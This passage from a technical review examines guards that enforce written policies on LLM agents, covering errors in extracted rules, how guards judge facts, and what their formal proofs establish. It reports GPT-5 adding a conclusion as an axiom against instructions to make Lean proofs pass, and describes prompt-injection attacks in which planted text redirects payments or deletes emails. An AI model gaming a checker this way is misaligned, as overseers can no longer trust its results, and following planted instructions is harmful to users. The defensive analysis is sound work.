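Simple methods were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed rules about order or information flow. The medical policy also contains 23 of the 33 requirements that a program could not enforce. In the two policies written by people, a program could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. The researchers made these judgments themselves, but they backed many of them with working checks. They left out ten medical requirements because the checks needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

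The 82% for the airline is consistent with PolicyGuard's finding that two thirds of the same policy depends on more than a call's arguments, because Hong and colleagues allow developers to change the software around the agent. A program can ask the customer directly and record the answer, so a verifier doesn't have to judge whether the customer's message amounts to a yes.

The remaining 26% of the requirements fall into four groups. Some concern style, such as a medical assistant's duty to remain neutral. Others forbid the agent from giving information that didn't come from the user or a tool. A third group prescribes a procedure, such as collecting the customer's details before the trip details. The rest require common sense, such as the airline's rule against offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it".

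Enforcing the other 74% did not reduce task success. With GPT-5 as the agent, success rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical tasks. The airline gain could easily be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without the checks, the agent broke at least one enforceable requirement in between 20% and 23% of tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can correct itself when its call fails with a clear explanation, whereas an unguarded agent finishes with the wrong result.

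### Why a requirement resists rules

A requirement may seem to need a model's judgment because its wording is vague, because the software doesn't expose a fact needed to check it, or because it governs what the agent says. Better engineering can deal with the last two, though sometimes with serious drawbacks.

Vague wording is the real obstacle. Suppose a customer writes, "This delay ruined my holiday. What are you going to do about it?" Two careful readers could disagree about whether this is an explicit request for compensation, and rereading the conversation wouldn't settle it. A model will give an answer, but the policy doesn't determine whether that answer is right. Hong and colleagues suggest a precise substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, an earlier version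 of the paper, the customer only had to mention the word. A program can enforce either rule, but both would block compensation for this customer's message, so adopting either would change the airline's policy.

Facts missing from the tool call are easier to deal with. In the airline benchmark as Hong and colleagues describe it, the tool that cancels a ticket takes only the ticket's number, so a guard that sees only the call can't tell who is asking. They added the customer's ID as a second argument and had the program compare it with the ticket's owner. They made similar additions to 6 of 16 airline tools and 6 of 8 medical ones. An agent could still defeat this check by looking up the owner and entering that ID, so taking the ID from the customer's login would be safer.

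Confirmation can work the same way. If the customer presses a button under a summary of the booking, the gate receives the click along with the call and can tell apart the two bookings that looked identical in PolicyGuard's proof. The airline would still have to decide whether one click may cover several changes. Yu and colleagues found 77 disagreements between their rule checker and a model, and 24 of them were about this question.

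Users can't press a button during a phone call, but even there a model isn't clearly better than a program. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, compared a program's and a model's judgments on the same 744 points in recorded conversations, such as whether the agent had stated the right payment. Among the disagreements the researchers reviewed, the model was right in seven cases and the program in eight. The program had trouble with spoken language, while the model sometimes overlooked evidence or contradicted itself.

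The NOMOS gate and PolicyGuard check only tool calls, so neither enforces requirements about what an agent says. If an agent promises a refund, neither guard will detect it unless the agent tries to pay. Such promises can be expensive. Hong and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer misled by its chatbot. But software can hold a message before it goes out, just as it holds a tool call. It can also replace free text with a prepared form. For example, the personal assistant that FORGE guards could answer questions about its owner's calendar with only "free" or "busy", and then no model would have to check whether the reply reveals a medical appointment. Prepared forms make the conversation stiffer, though, which may defeat the purpose of using a language model.

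Many requirements mix vague and precise conditions, which a guard can check in different ways. For a delayed flight, the airline's policy allows a certificate of $50 per passenger. The customer must have asked for compensation, must have changed or canceled the reservation, and must have silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. A program can look up the status, insurance, cabin and changes to the reservation, and calculate the amount. The guard needs a model only to judge whether the customer complained about a delay and asked for compensation.

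## Whether the extracted rules say what the policy says

The prompt that ShieldAgent uses to extract rules contains a worked example with its logic the wrong way round. The policy sentence is "only authorized users can access personal data", which Chen and colleagues translate, in effect, as:

`(authorized AND legitimate_need) IMPLIES access`

The sentence doesn't mention a legitimate need, so suppose that every user has one. That leaves four cases:

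| Authorized | Opens the data | Under the sentence | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | allowed | violation |
| no | yes | violation | allowed |
| no | no | allowed | allowed |

An authorized user who leaves the data alone breaks the formula, and an unauthorized user who opens it doesn't. The formula makes access a duty for authorized users and places no limit on anyone else. A correct translation turns the implication around:

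`access IMPLIES authorized`

The GitLab rules that Chen and colleagues print, such as the one about deleting confidential data, run in the correct direction, so the model evidently doesn't always copy the mistake in the worked example. But worked examples are meant to be imitated, so the model may repeat the mistake in other rules.

GuardAgent's printed prompt contains a similar slip. It requires `vaccine == false` for booking a flight, while the paper's appendix gives the required value as true. This may be only a misprint, because GuardAgent with GPT-4 did well on that rule. The test set contains 12 forbidden cases in which an unvaccinated user tries to book a flight, and GuardAgent would have allowed all 12 if it had received the reversed condition and followed it. The model may also have received the wrong condition and inferred the intended rule. A gate, however, would apply the condition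 as written and block every vaccinated user from booking a flight.

Restricting the form in which a model writes its rules can prevent some reversals. In early extractions for the NOMOS gate, Yu and colleagues let the model write freely, and for one policy its rules blocked the permitted case. They then restricted it to conditions of the form "block when ..." and used a program to determine whether each rule was a prohibition or a precondition. They report that the reversed rules disappeared. Cedar, the language AWS uses, gives similar protection because its rules can only permit or forbid. It denies any request that no rule permits, so "permit access if authorized" keeps everyone else out unless another rule lets them in.

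### Defects in the rules that NOMOS extracted

Yu and colleagues also counted the extracted rules that could not have worked as written. They ran a 26-billion-parameter model on each customer-service policy five times, which produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. Of these, 29 airline candidates (37%) and 7 retail candidates (13%) had a structural defect.

| Defect | Airline | Retail | Example |
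|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | The agent must log the customer in before using the login tools |
| The rule demands confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | A condition about travel insurance guards the tool that changes flights |
| Nothing can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | The rule requires a login at a desk that has no login tool |
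| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | A condition about compensation also applies to bookings |

The five readings cover the same text, so the totals include some mistakes more than once. For example, all four retail candidates in the first row contain the same faulty login rule.

The rule stops the agent from using the two login tools, `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, until it has logged the customer in. A human clerk told to authenticate customers first would understand that the instruction doesn't apply to the login itself.

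NOMOS repairs the rule without consulting the policy again. A program finds the tools that can satisfy the rule's predicate and removes them from the set the rule blocks. The repaired login rule guards ten tools and no longer blocks the two lookups. The other checks compare the names in a rule with the published list of tools and arguments, then repair or reject the rule.

To test the effect of these checks, Yu and colleagues drew a new set of candidates and compiled it with and without them. With all the checks, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. Without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

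The checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues confirmed that the gate loads such a pair without an error or warning.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can also work as written and forbid the wrong thing. On a telecom desk that Yu and colleagues used during development, the policy requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because it names a real tool and a condition that a program can test. Restricting the form of rules doesn't prevent this error either, because "block when a bill is overdue" makes sense for other tools.

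The researchers exposed the problem with the rule by replaying recorded conversations, which requires no model or invented test cases. They worked out what the gate would have decided at each call in 456 telecom runs of an agent without a guard. In the runs that completed their task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that restores a customer's line, and they kept it there because it would have refused none of 44 calls.

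The replay flags a rule for a particular tool if the rule refuses at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. This threshold can miss rules that wrongly refuse a smaller share of calls. For example, the airline rule that wrongly refuses cabin upgrades in basic economy refused 15 of the tool's 43 calls in successful runs, well below the threshold. All 15 were attempts to change only the cabin. The replay flagged nothing on the airline and retail desks, and the only error it is known to have caught is the telecom rule that inspired it.

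A replay also depends on what the recordings contain. None of the successful airline runs included a compensation certificate, so the replay couldn't test the rule on certificates. A successful run can still include a forbidden call, because the benchmark scores some violations as successes.

The biggest gap is that a replay of this kind checks only for rules that block too much. Yu and colleagues wrote a policy for a travel assistant that lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user has asked for an event with that title and those participants. The compiled rule checks only whether the user has asked for some change. In one test, a user asked the agent to send an email, and an attacker's planted text told it to create an event about booking a hotel room. The gate let the agent create the event. A stricter rule from another extraction of the same policy would have blocked it.

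Some clauses never become rules. The model proposed candidate rules for only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that the gate let through, 21 fell under two clauses that had no rule. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one.

### Votes and translation back into English

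NOMOS keeps only candidates that appear in a majority of the five extractions. The vote removes one-off errors, but a model that misreads a clause once may well misread it again. When the researchers switched off the check for self-blocking rules and left the vote on, the faulty login rule passed the vote and entered the final set. Switching off only the vote added one rule per desk, and all of the added rules could function.

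In ShieldAgent's refinement loop, a model checks the extracted rules for vague predicates and revises them. This can miss a rule that is precise but reverses an implication in the policy.

FORGE's developers test translations more thoroughly. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, set two requirements. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule, and *faithfulness* means that the policy justifies every rule. Their process works as follows:

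1. A model splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition.
2. It translates them into Datalog, and every rule cites the number of its requirement. The process then looks for requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement.
3. A model describes each rule in plain English without seeing the original text, and the process compares the description with the requirement. Hiding the original makes it harder for the model to read the intended meaning into a badly written rule.
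4. The process compares the rules' assumptions with recorded runs, for example about which label marks a customer's messages. A rule that looks for the wrong label never applies and never causes an error message.
5. A model acting as judge reads the policy and the conversation at each recorded decision. The process revises the rules until they agree with the judge, unless the judge turns out to be wrong.

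The researchers ran this process five times on the airline policy, using recordings from ten tasks. They tested each translation on three other tasks, with five attempts per task. With two of the translations, the guarded agent succeeded in all 15 attempts, as it did with a policy written by hand. With the other three, it succeeded in 14, 13 and 10. Five translations from an earlier version of the process did slightly worse on average, and the worst led to 8 successes.

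Seven of the eight failures in the main test came from a single task, in which the gate refused a cancellation. The airline's policy offers several grounds for canceling:

`business_class OR canceled_by_airline OR booked_within_24_hours OR (insured AND covered_reason)`

The reason for canceling matters only to a customer who relies on insurance. The main mistake in the faulty translations was to demand a covered reason for every cancellation:

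`covered_reason AND (business_class OR canceled_by_airline OR ...)`

A business-class passenger who gives no reason may cancel under the policy but not under the translation. Some translations also required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation. The handwritten policy also failed to match this customer's wording of the reason, but it didn't require the reason, so the mistake did no harm.

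Every translation had agreed with the judge on all the recorded decisions. But the recordings that led to this error contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge ruled all three violations, so a rule forbidding every cancellation would also have agreed with the judge. The translator and the judge also ran on the same model, so a misreading they shared would cause no disagreement. Translating the rules back into English didn't prevent the error either, perhaps because it compares one rule with one requirement, while the mistake was in how several conditions fit together.

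### A generator and two critics

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses both a fixed program and a model to check the extracted rules. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules in Cedar, a policy language, from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy. Cedar's software then checks the syntax, checks the names in the rules against the tools, and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. A smaller model judges whether the rules preserve the meaning of the original. Gemini receives the problems found by both checks and rewrites the rules.

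The program can verify that the rules are well formed and consistent with one another, but checking that they match the policy's meaning still depends on a model's judgment.

Mondl and colleagues tested the process on the medical-records policy that Hong and colleagues had generated. By their count, the policy has 88 rules, and Hong and colleagues had written checks for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs against the Cedar rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. On tasks designed to provoke violations, they blocked all 99. Mondl and colleagues took the large number of blocks as evidence that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the earlier checks did.

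A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored at least as well on both. Many of the blocks may be correct, since the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change, and an agent that does neither breaks the policy. But Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many blocks were justified or whether an agent could still do its work under these rules. Another model had also produced some of the rules by translating the program code of Hong and colleagues' tools into Cedar. The results therefore show that the process produces strict rules, but not whether those rules match the policy.

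### Generated tests and human review

Software developers usually look for such errors by writing tests. ToolGuard, the system by Zwerdling and colleagues, automates this. According to Yu and colleagues, a model writes examples that comply with the policy and others that violate it, and the system regenerates its checking code until the code handles them all correctly. A test with a business-class passenger who gives no reason for canceling would have exposed the error in the FORGE translations. But someone has to think of that case, and a model that wrongly requires a reason for every cancellation would probably label it a violation.

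A person who knows the airline's business could label it correctly. NOMOS makes this kind of review easier by storing the original policy sentence with each rule. Anyone who compares the travel assistant's calendar rule with its sentence can see that the rule ignores the event's title and participants. A missing rule is harder to spot because reviewers have no rule to compare with the policy, so FORGE's numbered requirements help human reviewers too.

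However, people make some of the same mistakes as models. Yu and colleagues wrote their own set of airline rules to measure violations, and it contains the same overly broad ban on changing basic-economy bookings. When they compared the two sets on recorded calls, the handwritten rules agreed with all 228 refusals by the compiled rules, including refusals of permitted upgrades. Only a third check, by a model that had the full policy, revealed those errors. People who read the ShieldAgent and GuardAgent papers before publication also missed the mistakes in their prompts.

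### Whether models game the translation

The errors so far look like misreadings. But a model that has to satisfy a checker could also distort the translation to make it pass. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this behavior in 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and a conclusion that may be true, false or undecidable from the premises. The model has to translate the premises into axioms and prove or refute the conclusion in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that software can check. Lean confirms that the proof follows from the axioms, but it doesn't check whether the axioms match the English. A model could therefore cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

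The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with three runs per problem in each condition. In the basic version, the model chose its own answer and did the translation and proof in one step. In another version, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. In the last version, the model first wrote the axioms and then, in a separate stage, had to prove the conclusion without changing them.

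The researchers found no sign of systematic gaming when a model did everything in one step. When a proof didn't work, the models usually reported failure or uncertainty. In the basic version, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 examined 124 wrong answers from across the one-step versions and judged the translation faithful in 95. The hint had some effect, raising the share of wrong answers with an unfaithful translation from 16% to 35%, although these figures represent only 12 and 17 cases.

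In the two-stage version, however, GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instruction not to. In more than half of the additions that the researchers analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This happened more often after failed attempts at a proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

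GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handled one problem differently. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Proving the conclusion requires the additional fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion, and wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the proof trivial.

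Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's additions, because the axioms no longer match, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which is the same in both stages. The judge model didn't flag the mistranslation either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other unfaithful translations may have gone unnoticed, especially where the final answer was correct. They tested only two models, both now well behind the best.

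Extracting rules from a policy also differs from solving a logic problem. The model doesn't normally have to prove anything with the rules, so inventing a premise is less useful. The closest parallel is a process that sends rules back to the model until they pass a check, as the Cedar generator does, because the model might pass by weakening or dropping a difficult rule. The study didn't test this, but its two-stage result is a good reason to compare each revised rule with the original policy as well as the critic's last objection.

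### Whether stronger models solve the problem

The model that extracted the NOMOS rules is small by current standards, so Yu and colleagues repeated the airline extraction with one of the strongest models available at the time. Six of the stronger model's 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool they check doesn't have. Five of those six applied the travel insurance clause to the tool that changes baggage, much as the smaller model had applied it to the tool that changes flights.

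The stronger model also produced a rule that required a login before the agent could use any of the airline desk's 14 tools. The desk has no login tool, so the rule would have blocked every call. NOMOS discarded it when loading the rules.

These two kinds of defect seem to have been less common than with the smaller model, which produced 13 in 79 candidates. But one bad rule would have been enough to shut down the desk. The structural checks take milliseconds and don't call a model, so there is little reason to skip them, however good the extractor is.

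It is less clear how much a stronger model helps the rules capture the policy's meaning. Agents completed about as many airline tasks with the frontier model's rules as with the smaller model's, but a test with 50 tasks could easily miss a moderate difference. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes like the one about cancellations, where the policy is clear and the translation is wrong. But where the policy is unclear, as it is about whether one "yes" may cover several changes, even a perfect translator would have to ask the airline.

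## Who decides whether a rule's conditions are true

Even when a rule matches the policy exactly, the guard can reach the wrong verdict if it is mistaken about the facts. For example, GitLab's ban on unauthorized deletions fails if the guard mistakes a confidential file for a public one, or an intruder for an authorized user.

### How small errors add up

The GitLab rule forbids a deletion if the data is confidential and the user lacks authorization. Suppose a guard always recognizes a deletion and judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It catches a real violation only if it judges both conditions correctly, which happens about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The other 10% of violations pass, even though the rule and the logic are correct.

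| Data | User | Correct verdict | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| confidential | not authorized | block | 9.75% |
| confidential | authorized | allow | 4.75% |
| not confidential | not authorized | allow | 4.75% |
| not confidential | authorized | allow | 0.25% |

The guard does worst on violations because a mistake about either condition lets one through. The miss rate rises with the number of conditions. If a prohibition applies only when five conditions hold, a guard that judges each one correctly 95% of the time misses 23% of violations. To miss only 1% with two conditions, it would need to judge each one correctly 99.5% of the time.

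The result doesn't depend much on whether the guard's errors on the two conditions are independent. The guard would miss 5% of violations if the errors always occurred together and 10% if they never did.

Retries can matter more. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard of the same name and found that agents repeated the identical call after 30% of refusals without an explanation and 22% of refusals with one. If a guard judged the two conditions afresh each time, a forbidden deletion would have about a 40% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. A program that looks up an unchanged record gives the same answer however many times the agent retries.

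The 95% figure also depends on each condition having a correct answer, which is doubtful in the GitLab example from Chen and colleagues. They define confidential information as "Unauthorized access, modification, or dissemination of protected data", which describes an act rather than a kind of data. A model using this definition would have to guess which files are confidential.

### Where guards get their facts

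Five of the guards differ both in the evidence they use and in how they turn it into true or false.

| Guard | Evidence | What assigns the truth value |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | the target agent's input and log | a language model |
| ShieldAgent | web pages, screenshots and the agent's past actions | small trained models and moderation services |
| VeriGuard | the agent's input, output and other context | a language model |
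| NOMOS | tool results and the user's messages | a fixed program |
| LeanGuard | a database snapshot, a record of earlier events and the user's confirmations | a fixed program |

GuardAgent's model summarizes the log, and the code relies on that summary even if it leaves out a table that the query uses. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the hospital user's role and the web user's age or license came with the request, so the model could easily copy those facts and had to judge only what the agent was doing.

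ShieldAgent has to extract more information from its observations. Its formal check starts from the outputs of the models behind its Search and Binary-Check operations. These models can read both images and text, and each has about two billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

In *VeriGuard*, a model writes the policy as a Python function before the agent starts work, and a program verifier checks the function. At run time, another model call reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. The developers chose a model for this step because the data may be unstructured and fixed code would make the system less flexible.

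The model's prompt for this step includes a sample answer with an email address that is not in the text it was taken from. The text is a request to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", but the sample answer lists alex@example.com and dona@example.com. The same prompt gives a ban on emailing anyone outside the company as an example of a policy. If the model invented a company address for Dona while the agent wrote to a private one, the function would check the invented address and approve the message.

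NOMOS avoids this because a fixed program fills its fact store, the gate's record of what tool results and the user's messages have established.

Before each decision, a program in LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the relevant database records, checks the call's arguments and works out the facts that the policy needs. The design calls for users to confirm actions on a trusted screen outside the conversation. The screen shows the details, and the user approves one action with specific arguments. The approval works once, and it becomes invalid if the agent changes an argument or the relevant records change before it is used.

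Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop. An agent handling an exchange reads a planted note and tries to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent can make a corrected call once the customer has confirmed on the screen.

Their experiments tested only part of this design. The simulated customer in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had no screen to use, so a separate model read the dialogue and produced the confirmations. It made some mistakes, including an approval that did not preserve the customer's payment limit. The published results therefore still depend on a model to judge whether the customer consented, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover that judgment.

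Programs also get facts wrong. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 72 calls because the code that prepares its facts mishandled the precision of prices. A developer who finds such a bug can fix it for every later call, which is harder to do with a model's misreadings.

### When a fact is missing

Treating missing facts as false can be safe for one condition of a rule and unsafe for another. Suppose a rule forbids deleting a confidential repository without the user's authorization. If nobody has recorded whether the repository is confidential, a guard that treats missing facts as false will allow the deletion. If the repository is known to be confidential but there is no record of authorization, the same guard will block the deletion.

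LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than as false, and it denies a call if any relevant part of the policy produces an error. ShieldAgent can't do this because its algorithm must decide whether each predicate is true or false. In NOMOS, a prohibition lets the call through when the fact it depends on is missing.

A guard that demands evidence can block legitimate actions when nobody supplies that evidence. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. They gave the agents recorded permission to read data but not to change it. Attacks through planted text succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% without a guard. But the agents completed only 12.5% of their ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%, largely because many tasks required changes. In the telecom setting, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, the completion rate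 stayed at about 75%.

### Letting one judgment correct another

ShieldAgent's physical rules, such as the one that private information counts as "red data", are meant to repair some wrong judgments. If a model marks a file as private but not as red data, a guard can decide which judgment is wrong only if it knows how confident it is in each. Suppose it is 95% sure that the file is private and gives only a 30% chance that it is red data. Treating these as independent gives four possibilities:

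| Private | Red data | Probability before the rule | Probability after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 28.5% | 85.1% |
| yes | no | 66.5% | 0% |
| no | yes | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| no | no | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The rule excludes the second possibility. Scaling up the probabilities of the other three to total 100% raises the probability of red data from 30% to about 90%, while the probability that the file is private falls only to 85%. The doubtful judgment has been revised to fit the confident one, and a prohibition on deleting red data would now apply.

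This works only if the guard keeps the probabilities. ShieldAgent's published formula doesn't keep them, so physical rules don't affect its verdict. The guard could still recheck the file because of the conflict, but the published algorithm has no such step.

Probabilities would not prevent every mistake. If the file is public but the model is confident that it is private, the same calculation turns a correct judgment about red data into a mistake. And if a model mistakes a private file for an ordinary one, it will probably mark it as neither private nor red data. Those two wrong answers are consistent, so the rule doesn't detect the error. Physical rules also need a logical connection between predicates, and it is hard to think of one that would reveal whether a particular user has permission to delete a particular repository.

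### Why the agent's word doesn't count

An agent's statement that the user has approved a payment is poor evidence, because the guard exists to catch the agent's mistakes. The agent may have misunderstood the user or may be repeating an attacker's claim. If the guard accepted the statement, anyone who could deceive the agent could also get past the guard. More generally, untrusted text can mislead any guard model that reads it.

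Yu and colleagues tested the NOMOS fact store by extending AgentDojo's standard banking attack with claims that the account holder had requested and approved the change and that the payee was already known. Without a guard, 50 of 144 attacks succeeded. With the gate, the agent tried to carry out the attacker's call in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate refused every time. In seven runs, however, the agent redirected the payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allows. The researchers wrote this attack themselves, so an outside attacker might find a better one.

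A guard can see what the agent is trying to do from its tool calls, and what it told the customer from its messages. If an airline requires the agent to list the booking details before asking for confirmation, the guard has to read the agent's message to check that it did. The guard can confirm from the message that the agent stated a price, but it needs the airline's records to confirm that the price was right.

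GuardAgent's input doesn't separate these two uses, because the log contains the agent's reasoning along with its actions, and the model reads both. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the model only the agent's calls and their results.

A customer's message is good evidence of what the customer wants, but not of who the customer is or what they are entitled to. An attacker may also have planted facts in a database. Yu and colleagues describe an attacker who sends the user a small unsolicited payment and so appears in the transaction history as a known party. A rule that trusts everyone in the history would then allow payments to the attacker. AgentDojo's attacks only alter text in existing records, so the reported results don't cover this attack. A bank could trust only people the user has paid, or require confirmation for people recently added to the history.

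### Facts that someone has to read for

Once someone has entered a reservation's cabin class, an order's owner or a user's access rights in a database, a program can retrieve it without interpreting it. Confidentiality can also work this way if the company labels its repositories. Someone still has to judge what is confidential, but they can do it before any agent asks to delete the data, and the company can review the label. An out-of-date label will give the program the wrong answer.

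Other facts depend on the meaning of something new. Another of Chen and colleagues' GitLab rules reads:

`is_illegal_content IMPLIES NOT create_content`

No database can contain the answer for a post the agent has just written. A moderation service can estimate whether the post belongs to a category such as violence, but whether it is illegal may depend on the country and the context. Another GitLab rule requires retrieved information to agree with its source, so a guard has to compare the meaning of two texts. The logic of both rules is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether the predicate is true.

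Consent in free text is also hard for a fixed program to recognize. In the AgentDojo tests, NOMOS decided whether a user had requested a change partly by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay". It refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on its list. The test could also be too permissive, because it checked only that the user had requested some change. In eight office runs with Llama 3.3, the gate let the agent delete a total of 37 emails on an attacker's orders.

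Numbers caused a similar problem. The gate counted a file as named by the user if its number appeared in the request outside a date. In one run, it blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user wanted deleted. The agent then deleted file 1, and the gate allowed it because the request contained a list item numbered "1". A person or a capable model would be unlikely to mistake a list number for a file number.

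### What structured tools change

With structured tools, a guard has to read the conversation for far fewer facts. It can check eight of the ten NOMOS rules for the airline desk using only stored records and the call's arguments, which supply facts such as the number of passengers and whether a flight has departed. The cancellation rule also depends on the customer's reason, because insurance covers only some reasons. The confirmation rule depends on what the customer has agreed to.

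But these two rules produced about 83% of the gate's refusals. Some cancellations may have been refused for something other than the customer's reason, but most refusals came from the confirmation rule. Replacing typed consent with a button would therefore remove the main remaining need for interpretation at this desk.

Conditions are much harder to check on a web page. ShieldAgent receives a screenshot and a simplified description of the page's elements. To apply the deletion rule, it must work out what a button does, which repository the button affects and whether the page shows that the user has permission. A guard with access to the website's database could look up the owner and the access rights, but it will rarely have that access when the agent visits other companies' sites. Strangers may also have written much of the text on those pages.

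Even when a call's arguments are labeled, a guard can't always tell what the call will do. On DTap, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects. Nearly half were general commands to the operating system, whose argument can contain almost any program. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, with no price stated. Tools with narrower functions, such as one that deletes a single named file, would make many of these effects predictable but would make the agent somewhat less flexible.

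### Measuring the judgments themselves

The evaluations of these five guards score final verdicts, broken rules or completed tasks. They do not measure how often individual predicates had the right value, so it is hard to tell whether a missed violation came from a bad rule or a misjudged fact.

ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of broken rules on its own benchmark. If every rule had two conditions and every miss came from a wrong truth value, this would correspond to about 95% accuracy per condition. This is only a rough estimate of the accuracy required, because some rules have more conditions and the guard can also miss a violation by misidentifying the action.

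When Yu and colleagues compared their rule checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model made the 30 factual errors described earlier, which amount to 19% of the calls it judged. The researchers looked for factual errors only where the model disagreed with the checker, so there may have been more. They also chose a sample with many violations, so the rate could be lower on ordinary calls.

Sankar and colleagues had a model check recorded conversations for policy violations. It flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed. In 37 of these, LeanGuard had relied on a database fact that the model didn't have. For example, the model flagged several decisions to switch on roaming when the phone's record showed that the customer was abroad. Another 71 flags concerned whether the customer had consented to an action that required confirmation. A second model had produced those confirmations from the same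 kind of dialogue, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was right.

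## What the formal step proves

Once a guard has its rules and facts, only the calculation remains, and developers make their boldest claims about this step. Chen and colleagues describe ShieldAgent's checks as formal verification, and *VeriGuard* promises "formal safety guarantees" in its abstract. These phrases cover very different results, from the weakest, which concerns one run of one program, to the most ambitious, which covers every path through a plan for a whole task.

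### Running code and evaluating a trace

GuardAgent proves the least. Python runs the checking code exactly as written, so the same code with the same inputs always gives the same answer. But Xiang and colleagues prove nothing about the code, and GuardAgent writes new code for each request, so repeating a request may produce a different program and a different verdict.

CheckAccess, the hand-written function for hospital requests, never changes and is only a dozen lines long, so someone could prove that it grants access exactly when the permitted list contains every table and column the query needs. But nobody has shown that the code a model writes around it calls CheckAccess or prints what the function returned.

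ShieldAgent starts from a rule written as a formula. After models mark each predicate as true or false, code tests whether the rule holds. The result shows only whether the formula is true for those values. Even that could be wrong, because a model writes the testing code. A fixed program that evaluates any formula in the rule language would remove this risk, and the design seems to allow one.

Chen and colleagues write that this step runs "model-checking algorithms". That term usually refers to a more ambitious method, in which the user describes a system as a diagram of its possible states and the transitions between them, and the checker explores every path through the diagram. (The "model" is the diagram, not a language model.) If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

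Take an agent that asks a repository's owner for permission and deletes the repository once it has a yes. In the recorded run, the owner agrees and the agent deletes the repository, so the GitLab rule about confidential data holds at every step. Now suppose the diagram also lets the owner withdraw permission at any time, and the agent never asks again. A model checker would find this path:

1. The agent asks for permission.
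2. The owner grants it.
3. The owner withdraws it.
4. The agent deletes the repository.

The last step breaks the rule. Evaluating the recorded run can't reveal this flaw, because in that run the owner never withdrew permission.

A guard can enforce a prohibition without such foresight by evaluating the trace before each call. In the example, it would refuse the deletion at step 4 if it had a record of the withdrawal. But this is trace evaluation rather than model checking, and its result covers only the run so far and the proposed call.

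Chen and colleagues list Stormpy among ShieldAgent's tools. Stormpy is the Python interface to Storm, a model checker that calculates probabilities on diagrams of this kind. Using it on an agent would require a diagram of what the agent might do, and the paper's description of the method doesn't mention one. In the published algorithm, the verification step receives only a rule and the predicates' values. Chen and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for details of the framework, but in the preprint that appendix has only a heading. It is therefore unclear what Stormpy contributes.

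### VeriGuard and the policy function

VeriGuard's proof covers every possible input to its policy function, which returns True for "allow" and False for "deny". The model that writes the function also writes a contract made up of preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which must then hold when it finishes. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract.

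Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds of $500 or more. A simplified contract and a first attempt at the function might look like this:

```
requires: amount >= 0
ensures:  if amount >= 500 and the result is True,
          then approved is True

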